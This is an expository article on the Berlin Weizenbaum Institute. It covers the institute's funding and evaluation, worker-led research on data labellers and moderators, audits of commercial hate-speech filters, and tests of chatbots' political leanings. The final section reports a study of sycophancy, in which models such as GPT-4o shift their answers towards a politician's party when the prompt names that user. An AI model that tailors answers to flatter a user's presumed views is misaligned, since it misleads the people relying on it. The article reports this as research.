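# The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin: its research on digitalisation, AI governance and data work

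## How the institute was founded, funded and evaluated

The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin studies how digital technology changes society. Five universities and two research organisations founded it in 2017, and the German federal government pays most of its costs. Its staff include social scientists, lawyers, computer scientists and designers, and their topics range from loneliness among social media users to the regulation of digital markets. AI is one of many subjects at the institute, and the research on it deals mainly with the people who label data for AI systems, the behaviour of those systems and of online platforms, and the effects of AI on work and law.

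In its Digital Agenda for 2014 to 2017, the federal cabinet promised an institute to study the ethical, legal, economic and participatory sides of the internet, drawing on research already under way in Germany. The federal research ministry then held a competition for a "German Internet Institute". Several groups competed over several rounds, according to the *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024), an evaluation by the Wissenschaftsrat (Science Council), which advises German governments on research. A consortium from Berlin and neighbouring Brandenburg won. Its members were the Freie Universität, the Humboldt-Universität, the Technische Universität and the Universität der Künste in Berlin, the University of Potsdam, the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB) and Fraunhofer FOKUS, an institute for open communication systems. The new institute opened on 15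 September 2017.

### Joseph Weizenbaum

The institute is named after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist from a Jewish family in Berlin that fled to the United States in 1936. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he wrote ELIZA, a program he described in print in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning them back into questions. It disturbed Weizenbaum that people confided in a program that understood nothing. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the machines become, because good judgement about human lives depends on having lived one. The institute quotes him to the same effect in its brochure (Weizenbaum-Institut, 2026) and calls his criticism fundamental to its work. Its 2026 anniversary programme, "60 years of ELIZA,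 50 years of computer criticism", included a lecture by the historian W. Patrick McCray, announced as *Power, Corruption, and Lies*. The institute is still willing to try the technology, and in 2025 it ran a three-month trial of ChatGPT with 20 of its own staff.

### The consortium and the association

The institute's name refers both to the joint project of the seven consortium partners and to the Weizenbaum-Institut e.V., a registered association. The partners set up the association to handle support tasks, but it now employs most of the researchers. Understanding the institute's budget requires distinguishing between the two.

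At first the association did no research. The institute's 21 original groups were all based at the partner institutions, and the WZB coordinated them. In September 2020 the association took over the institute's central administration and became its legal representative. Two years later the original groups closed after five years, as planned, and 16 new ones replaced them. Nine of these were in the association, and a tenth moved there from Fraunhofer FOKUS in October 2025, according to the institute's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The other six remained at the four Berlin universities, the University of Potsdam and the WZB. The partners eventually want every group to be in the association. By May 2026 the institute had 17 groups, having added one on local digital public spheres.

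In 2025, the institute's 16 groups worked in four areas: digital technology and inequality, markets and public debate on platforms, the organisation of knowledge, and digital infrastructure in a democracy. A separate unit, the Weizenbaum Digital Science Center, provides methods training and runs a recurring survey, the Weizenbaum Panel.

The organisation chart of the Weizenbaum Institute (2025) divides AI research among several groups. "Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics", at TU Berlin under Bettina Berendt and Milagros Miceli, studies data work, which is the human labour of collecting, labelling and checking data for AI systems and of moderating online content. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which the institute runs with TU Berlin and the DAIR Institute, is part of this research. "Platform Algorithms and Digital Propaganda", under Elizaveta Kuznetsova, uses audits, in which outsiders feed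 chosen inputs to a system and record its outputs to find patterns or faults. "Working with Artificial Intelligence", under Martin Krzywdzinski and Philip Wotschack, studies workplaces, and Herbert Zech's group on norm setting covers legal questions. André Ullrich's group studies how the public could take part in designing AI systems and what environmental harm such systems cause. Angelie Kraft, who was put in charge of the institute's open-science group in December 2025 (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025), works on openness in AI research.

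Founding directors Martin Emmer of FU Berlin, Axel Metzger of HU Berlin, and Ina Schieferdecker of TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FOKUS led the institute during its start-up phase. On 1 April 2019 they handed over to a board of directors in which each of the seven partners has one seat, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Board of Directors* page. A smaller managing board runs the institute from week to week. At the end of 2025 its members were Christoph Neuberger as scientific managing director, Ricarda Opitz as administrative managing director, and two further directors, Sascha Friesike and Martin Krzywdzinski. Neuberger and Opitz were still the association's legal representatives in August 2026, according to an entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

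The institute had 139 people at the end of 2022, including student assistants. Three years later it had 173, of whom 120 were researchers, not counting the professors who serve as principal investigators. It holds an annual Weizenbaum Conference, which in June 2026 dealt with generative AI and society. It also publishes the *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*, which is peer-reviewed and free to read.

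### The WZB and the Humboldt Institute

The Weizenbaum Institute is not a department of the WZB, which is one of its seven partners. The WZB was the institute's first coordinator and houses the research group "Technology, Power, and Domination". It is also formally the tenant of the institute's offices in Hardenbergstraße, because the institute still depends on project grants. The state of Berlin pays most of the rent directly to the WZB.

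A second neighbour, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), causes more confusion. It is an older Berlin institute with a similar subject. HU Berlin, UdK Berlin and the WZB, all members of the Weizenbaum consortium, founded it in 2011 with start-up money from Google. The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann is a research director at the HIIG and, with Clara Iglesias Keller, heads the Weizenbaum group at the WZB. An events notice on the science news service idw lists Thomas Schildhauer, a founding director of the HIIG, as an associated principal investigator of the Weizenbaum Institute. In March 2025 the two institutes held a conference on open and responsible AI with Wikimedia and the Berlin University Alliance. They are legally separate, but their publication lists probably overlap, and a researcher can correctly be listed under both.

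### What it costs

In 2022 the whole institute had grants of about 12.3 million euros. The federal research ministry gave 11.1 million of that and the state of Berlin 1.1 million. In 2025 the association spent just under 9 million euros, 90% of it federal money.

These figures are not comparable, because the 2022 figure covers the association and all seven partners, while the 2025 figure leaves out the groups at partner institutions and most of the rent. The difference of more than a quarter between them therefore does not show a cut. A better basis for comparison is the *Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung* (2026) by the Senat von Berlin, the state government, which put the yearly cost of the whole institute at about 12 million euros for the federal government and 1.3 million for Berlin. So the budget has grown a little since 2022. The association's own spending rose faster, from 7.8 million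 euros in 2023 to 9 million in 2025, and 80% of it went on staff. The exact federal contribution is unclear, since the association reports about 8.1 million euros for 2025, but its entry in the lobby register shows a federal grant of about 7.25 million.

Third-party money, which researchers win project by project from funding agencies and foundations, made up only about 5% of the association's spending in 2025. This somewhat understates the institute's success in raising such money, since partner institutions also raise funds for joint research. In 2022, when nearly all third-party money still went through the partners, they took in 1.7 million euros, but 80% of that also came from the federal government.

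### The Science Council's evaluation

Outside panels reviewed the institute at the end of each of its two start-up phases, in 2020 and 2022. The Science Council's evaluation mattered more because it was a required step towards permanent funding. A working group visited the institute in November 2023, and the Council adopted the group's findings on 19 April 2024.

The Science Council found that the institute had developed impressively in a short time and that its research was of a high standard, sometimes combining disciplines in very innovative ways. It also found that politicians and officials valued the institute's advice, and it called the institute a pioneer of open science. These are expert judgements, based partly on publications that the institute chose as its most important.

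The Science Council's demands were equally specific, though the institute's own announcement, *Science Council confirms* (2024), gives them only a short paragraph. The institute rewrites its research programme every five years, which the Council accepted as a sensible response to a fast-moving field. To clarify the institute's long-term profile, however, the Council wanted it to say which themes and facilities would outlast each rewrite. The Council also asked for a clearer division of powers between the association and the partners, and for all directors to have posts at the association, so that nobody would mistake the institute for a loose alliance.

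Lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists publish in very different ways, so the Council also wanted indicators of success that work across disciplines. It asked for a strategy to raise more third-party money, with a target share. It also wanted permanent jobs, since every employee had a fixed-term contract at the end of 2022. And it advised the institute to check whether its public events reach people outside Berlin and Brandenburg and people without an academic background.

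According to the Weizenbaum-Institut's annual report for 2025, the directors have since adopted a third-party funding strategy and expanded support for researchers with applications. In December 2025 the institute launched a new database of publications and public activities to provide a basis for the indicators. Managers began to draw up criteria for long-term posts, and the board of trustees set up a committee to simplify the association's statutes. The leadership also agreed that research groups would remain the core unit, while the four areas would become more flexible.

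Most of this is preparation, and it is too early to expect much else. The database, for instance, has so far made it harder to compare publication counts between years. The institute recorded 248 scholarly publications in 2023, 255 in 2024 and 277 in 2025, but it changed how it counts them, which may explain some of the increase.

The Weizenbaum Institute aims to get 20% of its annual budget from third-party funding, according to its undated slide for policymakers, *Forschung für die vernetzte Gesellschaft*. With a budget of 13 million euros, that means about 2.6 million a year. Its new grants include one from the German Research Foundation (DFG) for the group on local public spheres. Another, announced in August 2026 in the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Forschung zum Einfluss von Desinformation auf demokratische Teilhabe Jugendlicher* (2026), provides about 600,000 euros over three years, which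 the Hamburg institute shares with the Weizenbaum Institute. That is about 200,000 euros a year for the two institutes together, so the Weizenbaum Institute would need many grants of that size to reach 20%.

### The wait for permanent funding

Since 2017 the institute has been funded by project grants that run for two or three years. Permanent funding would replace these with long-term joint support from the federal government, Berlin and Brandenburg. The German constitution allows such joint funding for research of more than regional importance, and the Science Council found that the institute met this condition "beyond doubt". The Senat later wrote that the Council had recommended permanent funding without reservation. That is stronger than the Council's own statement, in which it welcomes the plan and asks the governments to report within three years on how the institute has carried out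 the recommendations.

The institute had expected the change on 15 September 2025. On its slide, it blames the delay on the federal budget dispute and the early parliamentary election. As a stopgap, it applied for one last round of project money, which the ministry approved in July 2025 and which runs to October 2027. The slide's timetable lists a decision on 28 November 2025 by the Joint Science Conference, where federal and state ministers settle shared research funding. The agreement was still a draft with blank signature lines when the Senat von Berlin sent it to the state parliament in January 2026.

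The draft provides for up to 15 million euros a year, a modest rise for the institute. The federal government would pay half, Berlin about 44% and Brandenburg about 6%. Berlin would pay 10% of the total as the host state, and the two states would split the remaining 40% by the number of consortium partners on their territory, six to one. Berlin's contribution would rise from about 1.3 million euros a year to as much as 6.6 million from 2028, while the federal contribution would fall from about 12 million to at most 7.5 million. The institute could no longer pass the money on to its partners, which fits the plan to gather all research in the association. An international panel would evaluate the institute every six years, starting in 2030.

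The agreement takes effect only after all three governments have signed it and the Joint Science Conference has consented. Each parliament must also approve the money in its budget. The institute planned to have a new research programme and its budget ready in the second half of 2026, with the programme to run from 2028.

### Government money and independence

Funders have real leverage over the institute, which calls itself independent. The federal research ministry chairs the board of trustees. According to the institute's *Board of Trustees* page, the board must approve fundamental strategic, financial or personnel decisions, including changes to the research programme. The ministry also supplies nearly all the institute's money and decides on each renewal. The institute also has to lobby the governments it studies. In the Lobbyregister, it reports spending between 110,000 and 120,000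 euros on this work in 2025. The work includes expert advice on bills, but one registered topic is "Why Germany needs the Weizenbaum Institute".

Several things support the institute's independence. The German constitution protects freedom of research. The seven partners have seats and votes on the board of trustees alongside three governments. An external advisory board comments on the research, and the Science Council published its criticisms in full. Dependence on the technology industry, a common worry about AI research, is slight. The association reported no donations for 2025, and its third-party funders that year were public bodies, foundations and the Hasso Plattner Institute, which was set up by a co-founder of the software company SAP.

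Permanent funding would also prevent a minister who disliked a study from closing the institute quickly, although a parliament could still reduce its funding. Under the draft, a government that wanted to leave would have to give two years' notice. If the others could not agree on how to carry on, the institute would still receive 80% of its core grant in the following year and 70% in the year after, and the departing government would have to pay its share.

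Such rules guard against retaliation, but they do less to stop researchers from avoiding subjects that might annoy a funder, because such avoidance is hard to detect. The institute's open criticism of government plans is some evidence that its researchers speak freely. In 2026, for example, it asked for a series of changes to a justice ministry bill on digital violence, though the justice ministry does not fund the institute.

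## What data workers report about their own work

Most data workers get their tasks from outsourcing companies or online platforms and have little contact with the technology companies that use the results. Many sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to discuss the job. This makes their work hard for outsiders to study, so the Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to investigate it themselves.

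### From interviewing workers to paying them

Milagros Miceli, the sociologist and computer scientist who leads the project, has studied data workers since 2018. By 2024 she had interviewed about 100 of them, she told Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org. In Bulgaria she met Syrian refugees who labelled satellite images for use in surveillance drones. They suspected the images showed the region they had fled.

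In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli (2025) writes that she built a career on data workers' stories, publishing papers and winning awards for the research, while their conditions stayed the same and they got little in return.

In mid-2023 Miceli began to plan a different kind of project with Adio Dinika, a political scientist who had studied platform work in sub-Saharan Africa. Funders were wary of a project that invited workers to name the companies they worked for and organise against them. Timnit Gebru was the first to agree. She had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do AI research independently of the technology industry. DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin share the funding, and Miceli has a post at all three. The federal research ministry also paid for part of the work.

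The Data Workers' Inquiry opened to the public on 8 July 2024. According to its launch announcement, it involved 15 data workers from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon and Germany at the time.

The idea comes from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published 100 questions for French workers about their jobs. He argued that only workers could describe their conditions with full knowledge, and that answering the questions would help them act together. Italian Marxists revived such inquiries in the twentieth century, and in 1999 a collective called Kolinko ran one in call centres. Miceli's team combined this tradition with participatory action research, a mainly Latin American approach in which researchers and communities study a problem together in order to change it.

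The team set out its method in a conference paper by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025), *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. A person has epistemic authority on a subject when others accept their account as knowledge rather than only as raw material for an expert to analyse. Patients, for example, usually have this authority about their pain but not about its cause. Miceli and her co-authors want data workers to have it about their conditions and the reasons for them. This goes against common practice in the field. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, drew on interviews with 75 technologists and found that some work on AI ethics had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers.

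### How an inquiry works

Recruitment began with workers Miceli knew from earlier research, then spread through their networks. Candidates had to do data work and be involved in organising in some way, such as through a union or works council. Participants agreed to do 50 to 70 hours of research over two to three months. The project paid them €35 an hour, which matched the pay of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany and was the most the team could afford. A moderator in Nairobi on a basic wage of $1.50 an hour would earn less than a twentieth of that.

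Each community researcher chooses a question and a method, usually interviewing or surveying co-workers. The team trains them in research methods and provides an adviser who, where possible, speaks their language. Each inquiry has its own budget, which the community researcher can use to pay interviewees, illustrators or translators. Community researchers also choose the format, so the results include comics, films, podcasts and written reports.

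Miceli had the most doubts about editing. She wanted a wide audience to follow the pieces, but each suggested change felt to her "like a small betrayal". Some workers needed a lot of help with structure, and the team hired a copyeditor for at least one of them. As a result, readers cannot always tell which choices in the published pieces were the worker's.

Local lawyers check each piece before publication for legal risks to its author. The workers decide whether to use their own names and whether to name their employers. Three Facebook and Instagram moderators in Germany named Telus Digital, the Canadian outsourcing company that employed them, and its client Meta. They hid their identities with pseudonyms and distorted voices, and recorded their podcast in German because their accents in English might have identified them.

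The project also offers therapy, which it added only after some community researchers found that the interviews brought back their own trauma. Miceli regrets not arranging it earlier. Finished pieces go online under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, partly so that journalists can quote them without asking the workers to go through their stories again.

By May 2025 the Data Workers' Inquiry had published 16 pieces and planned eight more for that year. In August 2026 its website listed 24 inquiries across nine countries. Miceli and her co-authors name ten, perhaps because some workers, such as a Venezuelan living in Colombia, have ties to two.

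### Moderating the Tigray war

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian journalist, spent about two years moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an American outsourcing company working for Meta. Sama laid off 260 moderators in early 2023 after Meta ended the contract. Her report, *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024), draws on her own experience and on interviews with more than 15 former colleagues, whose names she changed.

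The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, began in November 2020 and lasted two years. People used Facebook to call for the killing of Tigrayans and to share footage of massacres. Gebrekidan reports that Sama hired its first eight speakers of Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, in March 2021. (She puts this a year into the war, but by her own dates it was four months.) Sama added about a dozen more in 2022. Most of the Tigrinya moderators were refugees, and they watched videos of the war without knowing whether their families were alive.

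Sama put them in a team of about 38 people with speakers of Amharic, although the war had set the two groups against each other. Every two weeks the team met to discuss posts its members had disagreed on. Some of these arguments were so bitter that managers could not settle them.

Moderators had 50 seconds for each post. They had to keep their accuracy at 90% or more to earn a bonus of $100 a quarter. They got two 20-minute "wellness breaks" a week, which Sama later shortened or withdrew. Gebrekidan's interviewees described panic attacks, insomnia and heavy drinking. They also said that the company's counsellors lacked qualifications and did not keep what they heard confidential.

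Gebrekidan is most convincing on what she and her colleagues observed directly, such as staff numbers, shifts and quotas, which the company could easily correct if she were wrong. Some of her conclusions go further than her evidence. She writes that most moderators became addicted to drugs or other harmful habits after about a year, but 15 or so interviews cannot establish this for an office of more than 200 people. At least one of the refugees also arrived with trauma from the war, so the interviews cannot show how much of the later illness came from the job.

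Miceli draws a still larger conclusion from the report, writing that the platforms hired too few moderators to contain the hatred and that lynchings were among the consequences. This is plausible, but Gebrekidan could count only her colleagues in Nairobi, and Meta may have had Tigrinya speakers elsewhere. She also could not test what a larger team would have prevented. A separate DAIR study, reported in allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, also found serious failures of moderation. Its researchers included former moderators, so its evidence partly overlaps with Gebrekidan's.

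### Migrant women in Nairobi

Botlhokwa Ranta moved from Soweto in South Africa to Nairobi in 2021 to moderate content for Sama. She joined the Data Workers' Inquiry with three co-workers, but they disagreed and went on to separate projects. Ranta interviewed other migrant women about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. Eight women from several African countries tell their stories in the resulting zine, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024).

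Ranta begins with her own story. Two months after she arrived, her sister died, and her supervisors refused to move Ranta to less disturbing material. When she was pregnant, a doctor advised 14 days of rest, but Sama had her working from home after three days. Later, when her baby fell seriously ill, she tried to claim on the national health insurance. She learned that Sama had stopped paying her contributions three months after she arrived but kept deducting them from her wages. Payslips and insurance records could confirm or refute this.

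Ranta reports that after the layoffs, Sama refused to pay for foreign workers' flights home unless they accepted its severance offer, which she turned down. Through her inquiry she found a group of former Sama workers, mostly migrant women, stranded in Nairobi with debts, unpaid rent and expiring visas, and she began to look for help. The Data Workers' Inquiry and Superrr, a non-profit in Berlin, then raised money for new passports and plane tickets, and eleven women got home.

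### Working conditions and the quality of data

Miceli argues that two of the films connect poor working conditions with poor training data. Yasser Alrayes, an engineering student in Damascus, made a short film about labelling data without adequate training. A Brazilian worker who calls himself Ruba made an animated video about a platform that promised flexible work but imposed strict deadlines, unclear rules and low pay. Ruba finally lost patience when he read his contracts and found that he was legally responsible for the data.

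People who do not understand the instructions, or who lose money by taking time over them, have good reason to guess. In her earlier research, Miceli met Spanish-speaking workers who had instructions in English, and others who had to label pictures of objects they had never seen. The Nairobi moderators' decisions also helped to train Facebook's automatic filters, so their rushed or disputed judgements may have affected later moderation. Researchers can use testimony to identify possible sources of error, but to find out how common the errors are, they would have to compare labels produced under different conditions.

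### What the project caused and what it supported

The eleven women's journeys are the clearest practical effect of the Data Workers' Inquiry, because Ranta found the group through her research and the project helped raise the money. The project's role in organising is harder to judge because it recruited people who were already active.

The works council at Telus in Germany was the workers' own initiative. Miceli writes in her essay that the team stood by its co-researchers when they founded the council, but in the methods paper she and her co-authors write that the workers already had one when they joined the project. Kenyan data workers also decided by themselves to set up the Data Labelers Association. They then asked for support, and the project helped to organise the launch.

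The project was more directly involved at the European Parliament, where the team helped to organise a panel of data workers and Miceli read out a letter from the Telus moderators at a hearing. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who had made an animated film about platform work in Latin America, testified on behalf of a network of her peers. But the philosopher and former moderator Sakine Mohamadi Bozorg had already testified at the Parliament in February 2024, five months before the project's public launch, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* page.

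Miceli and her co-authors write that the findings "directly informed policymakers", but they cite only Miceli's own essay to support this. The team has also published recommendations on a platform work convention that the International Labour Organization planned to vote on in June 2026. Neither is evidence that the project changed a law.

Journalists have used the inquiries as the team hoped, but have sometimes copied mistakes. Gebrekidan gives Meta's revenue as $2.5 billion a day, which is several times too high, and Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* gives the same figure.

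Companies have responded to similar complaints from other investigators. Telus told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that it had "a comprehensive well-being framework" and offered unlimited wellness breaks. Sama's managers responded to criticism from the labour research group Fairwork by saying they were committed to improving conditions. The Nairobi moderators disputed whether staff under pressure to meet quotas can use the breaks, and the companies' statements do not settle this.

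### How far the testimony can be generalised

The community researchers are not a representative sample of data workers. On its *Our Methodology* page, the Data Workers' Inquiry team calls membership of an organised group a "decisive" criterion for taking part. People who join unions or sue their employers probably have more complaints than colleagues who do not. Ranta and Gebrekidan also lost their jobs in the same round of layoffs and wrote while former moderators were suing Sama and Meta. Their accounts support each other, but both describe the same employer in the same period.

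A worker who breaks a confidentiality agreement can lose their job and, with it, their visa. The team says it chose people with experience of organising because they are better able to judge and manage such risks. Miceli told Dachwitz that a Telus moderator suffered retaliation in 2023 after testifying in the German parliament. A random sample would have exposed people with less protection, and would probably have produced many refusals.

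The project also supports campaigns that its findings help, so it has a stake in what it finds. Miceli and her co-authors do not claim to be neutral, and they argue that no choice of method is neutral. They add that workers get better answers when they interview colleagues, because their colleagues trust them and they know what to ask. This is a good argument for the depth of the interviews, but it does not show that the complaints are typical.

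The team also reports that one community researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made the organisers ask whether they had assumed that all workers shared their politics. Workers also disagreed about who counted as a data worker. Moderators in Germany included themselves, but some labellers on gig platforms thought moderators had too much legal protection to qualify. The team admits that even fair pay does not remove the imbalance between researchers in Europe and workers who could lose their income by taking part.

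Miceli does not claim that the project changed the industry, and the layoffs have continued. In *Wellbeing in Crisis*, Heyworth cites an April 2026 *Guardian* report that a Kenyan firm had sacked more than 1,000 workers after losing a contract with Meta.

### Surveys of African data workers

Two surveys help show whether the complaints extend beyond the project's own authors. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, a questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union sent through its network and 81 people answered. Nearly all were current or former moderators, mostly in Kenya, and 83% were out of work. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 89% reported low pay, 86% high emotional stress and 83% fear of reprisals for speaking up. Three-quarters said they lacked psychological support.

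The survey is also consistent with Gebrekidan's figures on pay. She reports that moderators at Sama earned about 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month, and 60,000 after a critical article in *TIME*. That is $300 and $450 at the exchange rate in Ranta's zine. The most common pay range in the survey was $251 to $500. But all nine respondents who earned more than $500 had worked at Sama, so pay there varied more than her figures might suggest.

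The second survey, reported in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026), covered a different part of the workforce. Its 134 respondents were data workers in Kenya, questioned in December 2025. Of these, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Sixty respondents saw graphic material every day, and respondents who saw more of it did not earn more. More than half said they had worked directly for a large technology company. That share may be too high, since some respondents in Pidoux and colleagues' study named both Meta and an outsourcing company as their employer.

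Low pay and exposure to disturbing material are therefore common well beyond the Data Workers' Inquiry. Neither survey can be used to estimate how common, because both recruited through workers' organisations and nobody has a register of African data workers to sample from at random. The surveys are also not fully independent of the project. Four co-authors of the first have contributed to the Data Workers' Inquiry, and one of them, Mophat Okinyi, also co-wrote the second. *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), a study of African moderators' mental health by Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, overlaps more with the project, since its co-authors include Gebrekidan, Dinika and a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute. Fairwork's finding of "a broader culture of fear" at Sama is useful partly because it comes from another group.

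### Labour and power in the criticism of AI

Miceli and colleagues begin with the people who produce AI systems and the companies that set their terms, while many critics of AI look at what finished systems do, for example when they discriminate or replace workers. The researchers think debates about AI and work focus too much on the jobs AI may destroy and too little on the jobs it depends on. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri made a related point when they called this hidden labour "ghost work".

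One objection is that data work, though badly paid, may be better than the alternatives. Ranta took the job because it seemed better than unemployment or another dead-end job in a shop. Wilson and colleagues accept that data work brings income to places with few formal jobs, but point out that this shortage of jobs also leaves workers unable to bargain. Miceli rejects the comparison with local wages and thinks people should instead ask why companies that earn billions do not pay more for work they cannot do without.

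Two of the moderators Gebrekidan interviewed had expected to work in a call centre, because that was what they had heard when they were looking for work. Such testimony bears on whether workers freely accepted the job, since that depends on their having known what it was. It cannot settle the moral question of how much a rich company owes its suppliers' workers.

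## Measuring AI systems, platforms and public opinion

Software now does much of the sorting that moderators in Nairobi did by hand, and several companies sell it to any website. Outsiders cannot see how this software works, so researchers at the institute have audited it, along with several chatbots. The researchers also use donated data and a yearly telephone survey to find out what people see on platforms and think of digital technology.

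### Hate speech filters

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) asked where commercial moderation services remove too much and where too little. They tested five services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, whose Perspective service screens comments for the *New York Times* and others. Customers send in a text and get back scores for categories such as hate or insult. They decide how high a score must be before a post is blocked or goes to a human reviewer.

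Between March and August 2024 the researchers sent about five million queries, using four public collections of sentences already labelled hateful or harmless. Half the sentences were hateful. The table gives results for two of the collections. Civil Comments consists of long online comments in which the abuse is mostly open, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has many stereotypes and veiled insults. A false alarm is a harmless sentence that the service flags, and a miss is a hateful one that it lets through.

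| Service | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, SBIC | Misses, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Every service missed far more veiled hate than open hate. Google's missed little because it flagged so much, including about half of the harmless sentences. For some groups, it wrongly flagged an even larger share. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection, 200 were harmless, yet Google's service flagged 385. Even if it caught all 200 hateful sentences, it also flagged 185 harmless ones.

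To find out why, Hartmann and his co-authors took sentences that mentioned a minority, swapped in the name of the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores for almost 35,000 pairs. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated how much each word contributed to wrong decisions, and found that positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences get through. Because the services rely heavily on the names of groups, they tend to block people who describe themselves or answer abuse, and to miss hatred that avoids the usual words.

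Some of the measured errors may be errors in the labels. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 of the services' supposed mistakes and judged between 2% and 13% of the false alarms, depending on the service, to be hateful. They were unsure about many others. The published figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen are also inconsistent. A false alarm rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 33.2% on a collection that is half hateful imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70%.

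Testing on a set of posts that is half hateful also makes the services look more precise than they would be in use. Suppose one post in 100 on a website is hateful and Amazon's service has the same error rates as on Civil Comments. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 92 of the 100 hateful ones but also flag about 740 harmless ones. Almost nine in ten flagged posts would be harmless, which is a good reason to have people check them.

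### Whether chatbots lean politically

Before German elections, millions of voters use the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire from the Federal Agency for Civic Education. Parties answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each of its 38 political statements. Voters do the same and see how well they match each party. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) gave the same task to language models, using 418 statements from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023.

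In January 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2.1 from Anthropic, and Command R+ and Command from Cohere. Each model responded to every statement ten times. Newer models have since replaced all six.

One statement from the 2023 Berlin election was "Berlin should accept more asylum seekers." The Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed, and the far-right AfD disagreed. A model that answers "agree" scores 1 with the Greens, 1 with the SPD and 0 with the AfD. If it answers "neutral", it scores 0.5 with all three. The model's agreement score for a party is its average over all 418 statements, as a percentage.

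GPT-4o's agreement score was 75.8% with the Greens, 71.7% with the Left, 71.4% with the SPD, 49.8% with the conservative CDU-CSU and 34.6% with the AfD. The paper also gives scores that count only exact matches. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that GPT-4o gave the same answer as the Greens on about 61% of statements and the opposite answer on about 9%. On the remaining 30%, either the model or the party was neutral, but not both.

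This matters most for the Claude models, which often declined to take a side. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers matched the AfD's on only 5.5% of statements, yet it scored 45.8% with the party. A model that always answers "neutral" gets at least 50% with every party. When Claude 3 Sonnet did take a position, it leaned the same way as GPT-4o, since it matched the Greens exactly on 27% of statements.

All six models leaned left on this test, though Claude 2.1 did so only slightly. It is less clear how much this shows about ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to tick boxes, and a model might give a balanced answer if it could write a paragraph. The Cohere models also tended to agree with any statement they were shown, unusually often, which raises their measured match with parties that agreed with many statements.

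Later tests mostly point in the same direction. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) used the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election and found average agreement of over 75% with left-wing parties. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) gave the same statements to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The models differed in how far they agreed with particular parties, and the wording of the prompt could affect the answers, according to a summary by DIW Berlin, an economic research institute. In 2026, DIW's president, Marcel Fratzscher, examined chatbots' policy recommendations in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* and judged most chatbots to be balanced. The exception was Elon Musk's SuperGrok, which recommended the AfD. These findings are compatible, because a model may lean left when it has to give a one-word answer but set out several positions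 when asked for advice.

### Flattery or steering

Batzner and his co-authors also tested whether chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Researchers often test for this by telling a model who the user is, and the team posed as leading members of parliament. One prompt began "I am Friedrich Merz" and gave the conservative politician's party, gender, year of birth and education. GPT-4o's agreement with the CDU-CSU then rose by more than 24%, compared with about 12% for Command R+ and 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

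The team reads this shift as steering by a persona rather than flattery. On this reading, the model treats the description as context and moves towards that person's known positions, whether the prompt gives that identity to the user or to the model. When the team changed the opening to "You are Friedrich Merz", which asks the model to play a part, the shift stayed about the same. If the model had been flattering the user, the shift should have shrunk, because the prompt no longer implied anything about the user's opinions.

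An earlier version of the study, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), lists the scores for GPT-3.5, tested in May 2024, side by side. Each row shows agreement with the politician's own party.

| Politician's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| CDU-CSU | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| FDP (liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
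| AfD | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |

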